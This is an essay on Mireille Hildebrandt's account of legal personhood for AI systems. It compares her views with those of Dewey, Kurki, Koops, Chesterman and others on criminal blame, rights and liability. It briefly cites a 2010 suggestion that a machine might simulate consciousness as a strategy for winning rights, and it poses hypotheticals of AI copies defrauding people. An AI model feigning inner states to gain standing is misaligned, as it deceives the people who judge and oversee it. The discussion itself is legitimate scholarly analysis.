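# Mireille Hildebrandt on legal personhood for AI systems

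## What a legislature grants when it makes something a legal person

Legal personhood is the status that allows something other than a human being to own property, make contracts and answer for damage in its own name. Companies, cities, foundations and states have it. Since the early 1990s, legal scholars have debated whether software agents, robots and other AI systems should have it too. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, has taken part in the debate for well over a decade. She studied law at Leiden and earned a doctorate in the philosophy of law in Rotterdam. She is a research professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and professor emeritus at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and the British Academy elected her an International Fellow in 2022. Her fullest textbook treatment of the question is a chapter of *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020), which Oxford University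 Press published in open access.

Hildebrandt argues that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, so studying the nature of machines can't settle whether AI systems should be legal persons. That is a political and practical choice, which depends on whether legal personhood would solve a problem serious enough to justify the new problems it brings. She adds a caveat for criminal blame and fundamental rights, which seem to require an entity that can account for what it did.

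Hildebrandt uses some terms differently from other lawyers. In her usage, a legal subject is any entity that can hold rights and duties and act in law. A human being is a natural person, and every other legal subject is a legal person. You and the company you work for are both legal subjects, but only the company is a legal person.

When a haulage company buys a lorry, the company itself owns the lorry and owes the price, not its director or shareholders. If the brakes are faulty, the company can sue the seller, and if one of its drivers knocks down a wall, the wall's owner can sue the company. The lorry is a legal object, something that legal subjects such as the company can buy, sell and have disputes over. *Legal Subject*, an online entry by Laurence Diver for a research project that Hildebrandt led, stresses how far this puts legal subjects on an equal footing. When one person buys a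 car from a multinational, the contract binds both in the same way, despite the difference in size and kind.

The scope of legal personhood varies. Human beings are legal subjects in private, constitutional and criminal law. In some jurisdictions, a company is a legal person in private law but cannot be charged with a crime. Readers would therefore learn little from a statute declaring robots to be legal persons until they found out which powers and duties came with the status.

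### The mask and the artificial lake

"Person" comes from the Latin *persona*, a mask, and Hildebrandt bases her account on two functions of a mask. It lets the wearer play a role, which in law means signing a contract, bringing a claim or owing a debt. It also hides the wearer. A court that orders a tenant to pay arrears deals with that person only as a tenant, a role with a short list of rights and duties. Hildebrandt values this separation between role and person because it stops officials from equating people with their legal status and so leaves people room to reinvent themselves. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) had already used the image of the mask, alongside the avatars of computer games. It describes both as roles rather than whole physical beings, with only the legal mask carrying rights and obligations.

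The mask's protective role suits human beings better than companies, because a company has no private self to reinvent. In practice, a company's legal personhood mostly protects the people behind it, whose houses and savings the company's creditors usually cannot reach. Anyone who proposes legal personhood for software ought to ask who would be behind it and gain that protection.

Hildebrandt argues that somebody has to confer legal personhood on human beings as well as on companies. She rejects the view, held by many writers, that people are legal subjects by nature and companies only by a fiction, with courts treating them *as if* they were persons. She also argues that an artificial thing is still real. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, she compares it to an artificial lake, which is a real lake. The comparison comes from a 1910 article by a legal writer named Machen, which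 Dewey quotes in a footnote to *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). The same footnote cites the jurist Pollock, who traced "fiction" to the Latin *fingere* in the sense of making rather than pretending.

Dewey argued that in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. He suggested using it simply as a name for a unit that bears rights and duties. Calling a company a person need not imply that it has a mind, just as calling a wine dry does not imply that it has the properties of dry solids. English judges once called an illegitimate child *filius nullius*, nobody's son. They knew the child had a father, and meant that he lacked the rights of a lawful heir.

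Dewey preferred to define a legal subject by what happens when it has rights and duties, rather than by an inner essence that all legal subjects share, such as a will. He thought that the search for such an essence in infants, charitable foundations and states had filled many books without producing agreement, and that courts had managed well enough without the answer. Trees and molecules fail his test because they would behave the same whether or not anyone ascribed rights to them, whereas people and companies act differently according to the rights and duties they have. Hildebrandt's short summary of Dewey omits this limit, which matters to her topic because a thermostat would presumably fail the test, while a trading program that adjusted its conduct to the penalty for breach of contract might pass.

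Hildebrandt uses history to show that legal personhood is a status people decide to grant. Slaves and women were human beings, yet legislatures and courts denied them the standing to own property, make contracts or vote. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the United States Supreme Court described black people as having had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". In other periods, prosecutors could charge animals with crimes. Article 1:2 of the Dutch Civil Code treats an unborn child as already born whenever its interests require it. The legal theorist Visa Kurki explains in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that such rules usually exist so that a child whose father dies before the birth can still inherit if it is later born alive. Hildebrandt considers even the present rule that every human being is a legal subject to be a political decision, based on the idea that governments owe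 each individual equal respect and concern. Diver connects this rule with the horrors of the Second World War.

Hildebrandt concludes that positive law, the law in force made by legislatures and courts, can in principle give legal personhood to "whatever entity". The grant depends on whether the lawmaker thinks personhood is necessary to protect rights, freedoms and interests that matter in law. This condition concerns the purpose of the grant, not what the entity is made of or whether it can think.

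History strongly supports part of this, since being human has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. It gives less support to the idea that there is no limit on what can be made a legal person, because the historical cases all involve living creatures, and companies are groups of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly observes that the religious and governmental bodies with legal personhood are all made up of people, though it also finds examples of truly non-human legal persons. It agrees with Hildebrandt that there is little question that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and adds that other states would probably recognise it.

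### Human, moral and legal persons

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "person" in three senses, which Hildebrandt separates. "Human person" is a biological term, though its limits can be unclear, as with the question of when a cyborg stops being one. A moral person is an entity that can act rightly or wrongly, which for her means acting intentionally and being able to give reasons. Natural and legal persons are categories created by positive law.

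Legal personhood is separate from having a mind or a conscience, so neither can be inferred from the other. A company is a legal person, but it does not follow that it has a conscience or an inner life. An enslaved adult could reason about right and wrong as well as any judge, but that ability did not give him standing to sue. Similarly, a statute granting personhood to an AI program would not be evidence that the program was conscious, and proof that it was conscious would not change its legal position. The proof might still be an excellent reason to change the law, just as the moral idea of equal respect led lawmakers to recognise all human beings as legal persons.

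In 2010, Koops and colleagues had classified persons differently, using a set of nested classes from Andreas Matthias, who had written a dissertation on machines as holders of rights. The outermost class contains all legal persons, the next contains legal persons who respond to moral reasoning, and the innermost contains those whom society fully accepts as persons. Every moral person in this scheme is already a legal person, which leaves no obvious place for a slave, who is a moral person but not a legal one. Hildebrandt's later version uses three independent questions and can account for this case.

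The philosopher John Finnis, whom Kurki quotes at length, rejects the separation and uses *Dred Scott* to argue against it. He argues that the judges went wrong because they let the law's own theory of who counts as a person shut out arguments about injustice. In his view, they should have begun with a true account of what persons are and read the constitution to fit it as far as possible. Hildebrandt can condemn the ruling just as strongly, but on her account the court misused a power that lawmakers really have, whereas Finnis thinks sound legal reasoning would have ruled the result out.

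This would matter if someone built a machine that was plainly a moral person. A judge who reasoned as Finnis does about persons would have a legal reason to recognise it at once. On Hildebrandt's view, the discovery would instead give whoever has the power to change the law a reason to do so. Kurki points out that the two views can lead to the same result in some countries, because a constitution may already contain a principle of equality or justice that, correctly understood, covers the new case.

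### Why a legal person needs human representatives

A company needs others to act for it. Its director signs the contract for a lorry, and a lawyer speaks for it in court. Hildebrandt treats this as a consequence of her terminology, in which legal persons are by definition not human and so always act through representatives. Diver adds that at least one representative must be a natural person.

The definition leads to that result only with some further steps. Standing trial or defending a claim requires someone who can form intentions and make deliberate choices. Koops and colleagues observed that entities without this ability will always need representation by entities that have it, which "at this point in time" means human beings. In most jurisdictions, a representative's acts cannot bind anyone unless the representative is itself a legal subject. One company might represent another, but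 it would need its own representative, and so on until the representative is a human being.

So even if an AI system were a legal person, people would still have to receive claims, instruct lawyers and release money on its behalf. Courts would also have fewer punishments to choose from. They cannot imprison a company, for example, though they can fine it, close its operations or dissolve it.

However, the word "always" looks too strong. It rests on a fact about what non-human entities can do now, as the phrase "at this point in time" implies. Some natural persons also need a representative. A newborn can own a house, but a guardian has to manage it, and Kurki argues that the guardian really bears the duties that come with it. The need for a representative seems to depend on the ability to act, which happens to coincide with the line between human beings and companies.

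### Kurki's bundle of incidents

Kurki is a useful check on Hildebrandt because he shares her starting point and then takes the status apart. Most lawyers, he says, define a legal person as anything that holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Dewey's unit that bears rights and duties is a definition of this sort. But animals have legal protection against cruelty, and slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, and hardly anyone calls either group legal persons. Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents". A legal person has a good number of them, and need not have them all:

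- protections and holdings: safeguards for life, liberty and body, the capacity to benefit from contracts and to own property, and a bar on anyone else owning the holder;
- remedies: standing in court, the status of victim in criminal law, and the capacity to suffer harm that courts recognise;
- competences: the power to manage these things without a representative, for instance by making contracts;
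- responsibility under criminal law, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and other branches.

A newborn has the protections and remedies only. An adult of sound mind has the whole list.

The theory is useful for showing when a statute grants less than its wording suggests. A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel reads this as a real grant of rights. Kurki doubts it, and notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. Even if the robots held some rights, they would lack nearly everything on the list. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably compensate its owner. Hildebrandt's account leads to the same conclusion, since nothing in the provision lets the robot own property or make contracts.

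Hildebrandt and Kurki agree that human beings, like companies, get their legal status from law, that this status comes in degrees, and that a legal person need not be a moral person. Kurki (2019) argues in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI system could make contracts without any felt understanding of what a contract is, provided the other side could rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing. Some of their remaining differences are in terminology. Kurki calls human beings legal persons too, and uses "legal subject" for anything that holds a right, including a protected animal.

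The dispute is over whether a legislature can grant legal personhood to "whatever entity" it chooses. Kurki asks whether a parliament could confer personhood on the sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022, and finds it hard to say what that would mean. He thinks a legal person must at least be something for which things can go well or badly. A parliament may validly pass any act its constitution allows, but in his view the act's wording does not settle what it achieves. A law that declares a river a legal person may be valid even if the best explanation of its effect is not that the river itself has become one.

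This gap is narrower than it sounds for someone drafting a statute, because the guardians, the money and the right to sue can work in much the same way under either description. Hildebrandt's condition that the grant should protect some legally relevant interest already excludes the coffee. Kurki's limits do not exclude AI, since a system that performed like a human being in enough legal settings could qualify even if it had no value in its own right.

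Kurki's analysis makes more difference to the question of *who* has received the status. Suppose a vet called Mary registers a one-woman company, Mary Inc. In Hildebrandt's terms, this creates a new legal person. For Kurki, it gives Mary herself a second legal platform, his term for a separate bundle of rights and duties. Now suppose a bank sets up a subsidiary and lets an AI system run it. On Kurki's account, the subsidiary extends the bank's legal personhood, and the AI system remains something the bank owns. He compares the arrangement to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund with which a master let a slave do business. The master's liability was limited to the value of the fund, he could revoke it whenever he liked, and the slave remained a slave.

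The result changes only when no one can revoke the arrangement. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could already place a limited liability company under an algorithm's control and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Kurki takes no position on whether Bayern reads the statutes correctly, but accepts that if he does, the AI system would be a legal person and would remain one even if it began to use the company against everybody's interests. Kurki thinks it would probably be a moral error for a legal system to allow this.

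## Whether an AI system could be blamed or claim rights

Most of what a company does as a legal person, such as owning lorries and paying damages, requires no mind. Committing a crime does require one, at least in theory, and so does claiming a fundamental right such as privacy. Hildebrandt thinks both make sense only for an entity that can reflect on what it has done and account for it. She has been asking since 2007 whether a machine could ever do this.

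### Automatic, autonomic and autonomous agents

Koops and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. An automatic agent does only what its program defines, like a thermostat that switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. An autonomic agent can change its own program to reach a goal better, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. A sensor network would qualify if it could reconfigure itself when some of its sensors failed. An autonomous agent (from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law) sets its own goals and the rules it lives by. This requires self-consciousness, and humans are the only example so far.

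IBM took the word "autonomic" from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts heart rate and temperature without conscious thought. Hildebrandt (2007), in *Ambient Intelligence, Criminal Liability and Democracy*, discussed homes that would work in the same way, adapting to their residents without asking them anything. A system is autonomic if it can alter its own rules, and autonomous if it can also reflect on its conduct. Engineers call self-driving cars autonomous, but by this definition they are at most autonomic.

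Koops and colleagues admit that the boundaries blur. A complicated program that cannot rewrite itself may still surprise everyone, particularly if it uses random numbers, and in practice it can work much like an autonomic agent. They suspect that the threshold between the two may end up arbitrary. They also imagine replacing a person's body parts with machinery one at a time, or a robot's components with human parts, and ask when the result stops or starts being human. They compare this to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap.

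Language models fall near the lower threshold and are hard to classify. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot change its own program, but its makers cannot predict its answers in detail either. If it is connected to a memory and can revise its own instructions, it starts to look autonomic. This matters little for criminal law, because blame and rights depend on the upper threshold, between autonomic and autonomous. Koops and colleagues are stricter about that threshold. They accept that it cannot simply be discovered, but they insist that lawyers may not draw it arbitrarily, since it determines who can be guilty.

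### Why blame needs someone who can answer

Hildebrandt argued in 2007 that punishing a machine makes no sense as retribution, because machines have no intentions. Hildebrandt also argued that punishment would not change machines' behaviour, because they do not learn from it and punishing one would not deter the others. The claim about learning is now outdated, since developers routinely train models with rewards and penalties that change how the models behave.

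Her main argument still holds, because it relies on another view of punishment, which she takes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On this view, punishment communicates censure. A court that sentences offenders tells them that they did wrong and expects some response. The accused must therefore be sensitive to censure, or they cannot learn from it. They must also be able to stand trial, which includes disputing the charge. A court that punished someone who could not do this would merely be disciplining them. Hildebrandt later borrowed Hegel's contrast between punishing a person and training a dog. Penalising a model during training seems more like training a dog, however well it works.

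Someone can take censure to heart, or contest it, only if they can reflect on their actions as their own. Consciousness alone is not enough. Animals are conscious, but Hildebrandt sees no indication that they are aware of being aware, and she thinks this is why we consider them unfit for legal punishment. Readers who think punishment is mainly for preventing harm can reject the argument from the start, since it does not show that penalising a machine would be useless.

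### Plessner and the view from outside oneself

Hildebrandt takes her account of self-consciousness from Helmuth Plessner (1892–1985), a German philosopher who trained as a biologist. She set it out in a chapter of de Mul's *Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology* (2014). Plessner sorts living things by how they relate to their surroundings and to themselves. Unlike a plant, an animal with a central nervous system has a centre through which its perceptions and movements pass, so it faces the world from a single point. Plessner calls this centric positionality. The animal lives in the here and now but cannot step back to notice that it does. Human beings can look at themselves as another person might, which Plessner calls eccentric (off-centre) positionality.

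Language lets people see themselves from someone else's position, and Hildebrandt illustrates this with a small child. If she points to the child and says "you are Charlotte", then to herself and says "I am Mireille", the child will at first copy the words and call herself "you". Eventually the child realises that she is "you" to other people and "I" to herself. She can then learn to anticipate what others expect of her and how they will interpret what she does, which Hildebrandt calls double anticipation.

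From this Hildebrandt derives four conditions for holding an artificial agent criminally liable:

- one can identify it as a single unit that perceives and acts;
- the harm is attributable to its action;
- it could foresee the harm when it acted;
- it could anticipate how others would read its behaviour.

Suppose a smart home learns when its resident showers and heats the water in advance. To save energy, it starts storing the water much hotter and cooling it at the tap, a routine that nobody programmed. One morning the valve reacts too slowly and scalds her. If the heating had run on an ordinary thermostat, investigators would look for a careless installer or a defective part. In the smart home, it is hard even to say what acted, because the boiler, the valve, the control software and perhaps a remote server with data from other people's homes all contributed, and none produced the routine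 alone. Hildebrandt compares blaming one component of such a network to looking for the part of a brain that caused a crime.

We could treat the whole network as one agent and accept that its routine caused the burn. If its software forecast the temperature at the tap, the network might even count as having foreseen the danger. But it could not anticipate that the resident would see the scald as a wrong done to her, or argue in court that the energy saving justified the risk. A prosecutor would have to turn to people and companies instead, such as whoever sold a system that could raise the storage temperature without a fixed upper limit.

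Sometimes there may be nobody to hold responsible. In Hildebrandt's example, a fridge and a toaster arrange a bread delivery without any human being aware of the order. The bread ends up next door, where it kills a neighbour with an allergy. Strict liability, a duty to pay without proof of fault, might be enough for compensation. She rejects it for crimes, because courts would be attributing guilt without establishing who was to blame. She is also uneasy about leaving such deaths to private law alone, since anyone rich enough to risk paying damages could then continue as before. She concludes that if responsibility becomes too diffuse for anyone to be guilty, we should think twice before building the infrastructure.

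### Full personhood and "posthuman" rights

The same capacity for reflection would also make rights possible. Koops and colleagues use "full" personhood for an entity that can be guilty of crimes and can claim fundamental rights, which they call "posthuman" rights when the holder is not human. Their examples are privacy, due process and bodily integrity, though each might need a new meaning for a machine. In their view, an entity must develop self-consciousness to qualify, because only then could anyone address it as a responsible agent and make it see its actions as its own.

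They develop this condition by discussing at length the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whose *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) set the terms of much of the later debate. Solum asked whether an AI system could deserve constitutional rights for its own sake. Some people object that only human beings can be persons, and he answered that our concept of a person might change once we met other things that were intelligent, conscious and feeling. Others say that a machine must lack something essential, such as consciousness, intentions, feelings or free will, and Solum treated this as a question for evidence. A third group follows John Locke in holding that people own what they make, and Solum replied that parents make children but do not own them.

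Koops and colleagues agree with Solum that it makes no sense to rule machines out in advance, but they would require evidence of self-consciousness, where Solum often wrote "consciousness". They consider the difference crucial because even a dog is conscious. They also doubt that the first self-aware machine would look like an android. It might emerge from many programs scattered across a network, and people might then have to rethink what a self is. In 2010 they saw no case for granting such rights yet, because the software of the time processed symbols without understanding them.

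Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, requires much less for personhood. He argues that people personify things to cope with uncertainty. When they cannot predict something but can communicate with it to some extent, treating it as a person lets both sides form expectations. The thing needs only a capacity to deal with "proto-meaning", not a mind. Teubner does not explain the term, but Koops and colleagues guess that he means the way a dog understands a command to lie down. Domestic animals and adaptive software would both qualify. Koops and colleagues extend this to avatars and pet robots such as Paro, a robot seal that people in Japan keep as a companion. They suggest that if the public became as fond of avatars and pet robots as of pandas, some scholar might well argue that these should have standing in court.

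Koops and colleagues reply to Teubner that trees and animals cannot explain their behaviour to a judge, so making them legal persons seems to be "a categorical mistake". This is too strong, because a foundation can explain itself only through its board and a newborn cannot explain itself at all, though both are legal persons. Koops and colleagues also accept that legislatures can in principle give legal personhood to any well-defined type of entity. New Zealand has given it to the Whanganui River, which has human guardians, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Their reply is a good argument against putting animals on trial, as a church court did in 1522 with the rats of Autun for eating the barley crop. But a guardian could still sue on behalf of a river, or even a robot seal. Koops and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that restricted personhood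 might make sense as "piecemeal engineering", though they think there are good reasons not to extend it to pet robots.

### The problem of guilty companies

Companies are an awkward case for Hildebrandt because they are not conscious, yet some legal systems convict them of crimes. American courts recognise their rights to due process and free expression, and companies elsewhere can also claim some privacy protection. Hildebrandt concedes all this, and Koops and colleagues even rely on corporate criminal liability. Where a machine has caused criminal harm, they would assign the criminal liability to another legal subject capable of autonomous action, such as a company or public body.

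One possible answer is that a company's rights are placeholders for the rights of the people involved in it. Something similar may hold for guilt, since directors can understand an accusation, dispute it, feel ashamed and change how the firm works. Chesterman also contrasts companies with AI systems, because a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human beings, while an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. This seems right, but it loosens Hildebrandt's condition. The convicted entity need not be self-conscious, provided that self-conscious people made its decisions and will hear the censure. This looser condition would be hard to apply to a company whose directors simply approved whatever an AI system recommended.

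In the chapter for de Mul, Hildebrandt also argues that criminally liable artificial agents would be entitled to vote, because a democracy lets those who are subject to criminal punishment help decide what counts as a crime. The example of companies weakens this claim too, since they can be prosecuted but have no vote in general elections. The same is true of most foreign residents.

Her caveat therefore works better as a claim about what a conviction would mean than as a limit on what a parliament can enact. A parliament could let courts convict AI systems. But if nobody in or behind the system could take the censure to heart, the sentence would amount to a fine or a shutdown imposed with the formalities of a criminal trial.

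Two criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, Simmler and Markwalder (2018), are more open to robot guilt in *Guilty Robots?*. They focus on a robot whose offence comes from its own "momentum" and which nobody can trace to a single programming step. They set aside robots that somebody deliberately programmed to offend, robots with faulty programming, and cases in which the program has to resolve a moral dilemma. They draw a parallel with human beings, whose acts may all have causes, but because we cannot trace them all, we attribute the acts to the person's will. Simmler and Markwalder argue that blameworthiness is a social construction, though not a random one, because it serves a function in criminal law. A robot could be guilty if society came to regard robots as suitable bearers of responsibility, which they consider neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future.

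Hildebrandt disagrees with them about whether the accused has to respond at all, but she too thinks that courts attribute causes rather than discover them. In 2010, she and her co-authors described intentional action as emerging when an agent responds to being called to account, and they were willing to assume that autonomous action exists even if it is only a "productive illusion".

Suppose that a robot killed someone and the victim's family felt better after a court punished it. Andreas Matthias argued that retribution requires only the victim's satisfaction. Koops and colleagues reject this, because theories of retribution do not depend on how a particular victim feels. Simmler and Markwalder would presumably need more than one family's satisfaction to justify the punishment. But if punishing robots became a settled practice and served the purposes of criminal law, it is hard to see on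 what grounds they could call it a mistake. Hildebrandt could, because the robot would still be unable to answer for its actions.

### Models that give reasons

If language makes the eccentric position possible, language models are at least serious candidates for it. When asked why it deleted a file, a model will produce a reason, often a good one. Models also use "I" and "you" correctly, discuss things that are absent and predict how a reader will take a remark.

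Koops and colleagues distinguish the standard an entity has to meet from how anyone could establish that it meets it. Their standard is self-conscious reflection, so a fluent explanation is only evidence, and its weight depends on where it came from. Charlotte worked out what "I" meant by talking with people who called her "you". A language model learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves, so it might produce convincing explanations whether or not it reflected on anything. Its stated reason may also differ from the process that led to the action, but that can't be decisive, because people misreport their reasons too. Hildebrandt mentions research on brain processes that precede the conscious decision to act.

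She is undecided about how far behaviour can settle the matter. In the chapter for de Mul, she doubts that Plessner would accept a machine that merely displayed intentions. But she also suggests treating artificial agents as if they had intentions, an approach she adapts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to see whether they live up to it. In a footnote, she goes further and wonders whether a machine that convinced a Chinese speaker over an extended period that it knew Chinese would in fact have learned to give the words meaning. The 2010 article contains a similar thought: if a machine simulated consciousness as a strategy for winning rights, one would be tempted to infer that it had at least some consciousness.

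Testing an AI system the way a criminal trial tests a defendant could give better evidence than asking it for an explanation. One could see whether it defends its account under hostile questioning, disputes the rule it broke instead of apologising to whoever complains, or acts differently afterwards because it has accepted the criticism. Models can already do some of this, but training can reward each behaviour separately, so even a good performance would be hard to interpret.

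Chesterman, who wrote with language models in mind, asks for more than Hildebrandt does. In *From Slaves to Synths?* he requires that a machine demonstrably experience the world, feel obligation and be able to explain both what it is doing and why. He thinks no system has yet offered such evidence, and he compares granting a machine legal standing because it sounds human to granting it to an eloquent parrot. Felt obligation is not among Hildebrandt's four conditions, though an entity sensitive to censure would presumably have something like it. Neither rules out that a machine could qualify one day.

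Even a model that passed these tests might not meet Hildebrandt's most mundane condition, that there is a single identifiable agent. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each in a different conversation. If one copy defrauds somebody, the accused might be that copy, the model as a whole, or the model together with the instructions and tools a customer gave it. By the trial, the developer may have replaced the model with a successor that has no record of the offence.

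## Whether legal personhood would help when an AI system causes unforeseen harm

A victim who wants compensation needs someone who owes her money and can pay it, whether or not they can take censure to heart. Usually she has to prove that somebody acted wrongly, for instance by ignoring a danger they ought to have foreseen. But the user of an autonomic agent, which adapts its own behaviour, may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If a court accepts this, the victim may get nothing.

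In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that society must either stop using learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Koops and colleagues use the term "accountability gap" for cases where an artificial agent causes harm and the law cannot hold any existing person liable. A legislature could try to close the gap by making the agent itself liable, which would mean making it a legal person.

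Hildebrandt would put three questions to anyone who proposes this:

- What problem would legal personhood solve?
- What problem would it not solve?
- What problems would it create?

The answers depend on what else the law could do for the victim, so they require a comparison with the alternatives.

### Why the law treats software as a tool

Engineers call software an agent if it perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. In Hildebrandt's example, a company that runs fashion shops is the principal, a salesperson is its agent, and the customer is the third party. When the salesperson sells a coat, the contract is between the company and the customer.

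A principal is bound only if the agent had authority. Actual authority is what the company gave its salesperson, either explicitly or by implication from the job. Apparent authority arises when the company's own conduct leads customers to reasonably believe that the salesperson may make the deal. If the salesperson had neither, the company can still accept the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Otherwise the salesperson is normally personally liable to the customer.

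Since a representative must normally be a legal subject, these rules do not cover the sales software in a webshop. The company must still honour the sales, but only because the law treats the software as its tool, like a vending machine. American law treats newer systems the same way. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as mere property, with no duties and therefore no direct liability.

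The comparison with a vending machine becomes awkward once software negotiates the terms. Koops and colleagues report that two German scholars, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, looked for a better comparison in German law. The software is unlike a messenger because it helps to choose the words it carries. It is unlike a child buying ice cream because it buys for its user, not for itself. It is also unlike a representative, who has to pay if he exceeds his authority, because it has no money. Wettig and Zehendner therefore proposed a new kind of legal person, the "Ltd. Agent", which companies would enter in a public register with a stated limit on its liability.

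### Who pays for the camera

Hildebrandt considers three responses to unpredictable agents. Courts or legislatures could keep treating the agent as a tool and make its user liable even without intent or negligence. They could refuse to recognise transactions that unpredictable agents make. Or the law could let people register an agent as a legal person, with certification and either insurance or funds of its own.

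Koops and colleagues mention a software agent that buys a camera outside its price range because of a bug. To illustrate the three responses, suppose Ruth tells her shopping agent to spend at most 500 euros and it orders a camera for 2,000.

If the agent is Ruth's tool, a court can hold that by switching it on, she agreed in general to whatever it ordered. She then owes the shop 2,000 euros for a camera she didn't want. She may be able to recover some of her loss from whoever made or sold the software, but she would have to pursue that claim herself, without involving the shop.

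If the law refuses to recognise the purchase, Ruth owes nothing, and the shop has to take back the camera and absorb the costs. The shop probably could not have protected itself, because an order from an adaptive agent looks the same as one from a simple program with fixed rules. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison raised this difficulty in 1996 and thought it would stifle commerce. Hildebrandt also worries about the effect on innovation. The rule also doesn't help a pedestrian knocked over by a robot, because there is no transaction to cancel.

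If the agent is a legal person, the law of agency applies. Suppose the register gives the agent's spending limit as 500 euros. A shop that could have checked the register can hardly say it reasonably believed the agent could spend 2,000. Unless Ruth decides to keep the camera, she is not bound, and the shop has to claim against the agent's own funds.

But if the register gives no limit, and Ruth has already paid the same shop for several purchases of about 2,000 euros that her agent made, the agent has apparent authority. Ruth then owes the 2,000 euros, just as she would if the agent were her tool. Hildebrandt asks how a case like this would differ from strict liability, and for the shop there would be no difference.

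Personhood changes the result only when the agent exceeds both its actual and its apparent authority. The loss then moves from Ruth to the agent's fund. Koops and colleagues suggest that an agent could build up such a fund by earning a small commission on each transaction, but Ruth, as its principal, would still pay that commission. Her losses would be capped, much as they would be with a payment card that had a 500 euro limit.

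### The robot with too little cover

The shop could check a register before accepting the order. Someone whom a robot injures in the street has no such opportunity, so it matters more that there is money to compensate them. Hildebrandt suggests that the law could even prohibit agents with a propensity to cause harm unless they are certified, registered and either insured or provided with sufficient funds. How well this would protect victims depends largely on how much money counts as sufficient.

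Suppose a delivery firm uses a registered robot with 100,000 euros of insurance and no other assets. The robot causes 300,000 euros of damage that nobody could have foreseen.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Firm pays | Victim bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the robot is liable | €100,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| The robot is liable and the firm owes any shortfall | €100,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The firm is strictly liable and the robot is its tool | €100,000 | €200,000 | €0 |

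The last two rows of the table are identical, so personhood adds nothing for the victim if the firm remains liable for the shortfall. If the firm is not liable for it, she is 200,000 euros worse off than under strict liability. These amounts apply only if the firm can pay. If it is bankrupt, she gets only the insurance money under all three rules.

A legislature could require the firm to buy 300,000 euros of cover without making the robot a legal person, just as many countries require car owners to buy insurance. This weakens the legal scholar Ryan Abbott's argument, reported in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), that limited legal personality could enable better insurance. Legal personality might simplify the paperwork, but an insurer can cover a risk whether or not the thing that creates it is a legal person.

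Freeing the firm from liability also gives it less reason to be careful. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of the accident, and a 20,000-euro sensor would prevent it. A firm liable for the full 300,000 euros faces an expected loss of 30,000, so it should buy the sensor. If only the robot is liable, its fund or insurer faces an expected loss of 10,000. Neither the firm nor the insurer would save money by buying the sensor, even though it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

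This is the main reason critics give for rejecting personhood altogether. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) argues that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility. She had argued against such persons in 2017 with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They expected people to use robots as liability shields, sending them to do legally risky work and leaving victims to sue the robots.

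Bryson, Diamantis and Grant cite as a warning the International Tin Council, a legal person through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states for the money but lost in the House of Lords in 1989, because their contracts were with the Council. Courts rarely make the people who control a legal person pay for its liabilities, and they would have few precedents for doing so with a new kind of legal person.

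They also worried about robots for which no one else is answerable. A legislature could require the makers to put money into a robot's account, but the money could run out. Courts can use other measures, including prison, against people who cannot pay, but these would be pointless against a robot.

The tin example understates the problem in one respect, because the Council's creditors chose to deal with it, while most accident victims do not choose to deal with the robot that harms them. But the objection applies to a particular way of drafting the law. A statute that kept owners liable for whatever the robot could not pay would remove most of their incentive to use it to avoid liability, along with most of the reason for making it a person.

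Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* (2025) comes close to this position. He points out that strict liability and liability for the acts of others can both work without giving an AI system any legal status. He would allow limited recognition in some contexts, as long as humans remain ultimately liable.

### Matthias's argument from fairness

Matthias was more concerned about unfairness to the people who would have to pay. In his 2007 dissertation, which Koops and colleagues discuss, he argued that operators and producers were becoming less and less involved in what their machines did, and that it would eventually be absurd to hold them accountable for it. He thought the machines themselves could earn money, manage a bank account, take out insurance and learn from court decisions, so making a machine pay could achieve the same goals as making a human pay.

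Koops and colleagues found this convincing for contracts and, to some extent, for compensation. But holding the delivery firm strictly liable does not imply that it was at fault. The firm pays because it chose to put the robot on the street and profits from it, while the victim did neither. Matthias's argument is stronger when the operator is someone like Ruth, who could not have controlled the agent and might not be able to pay for its mistakes. Even then, compulsory insurance would protect her without reducing the victim's compensation.

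Strict liability also has a gap, which the American lawyer Curtis Karnow identified in 1996. Victims don't have to prove fault, but they must still prove that the defendant's agent caused the harm, and courts usually recognize something as a cause only if its effects were reasonably foreseeable. Karnow thought this test would fail when many adaptive agents acted together across a network. He proposed a "Turing Registry" of certified agents, whose insurance would pay even when no court could identify the legally relevant cause.

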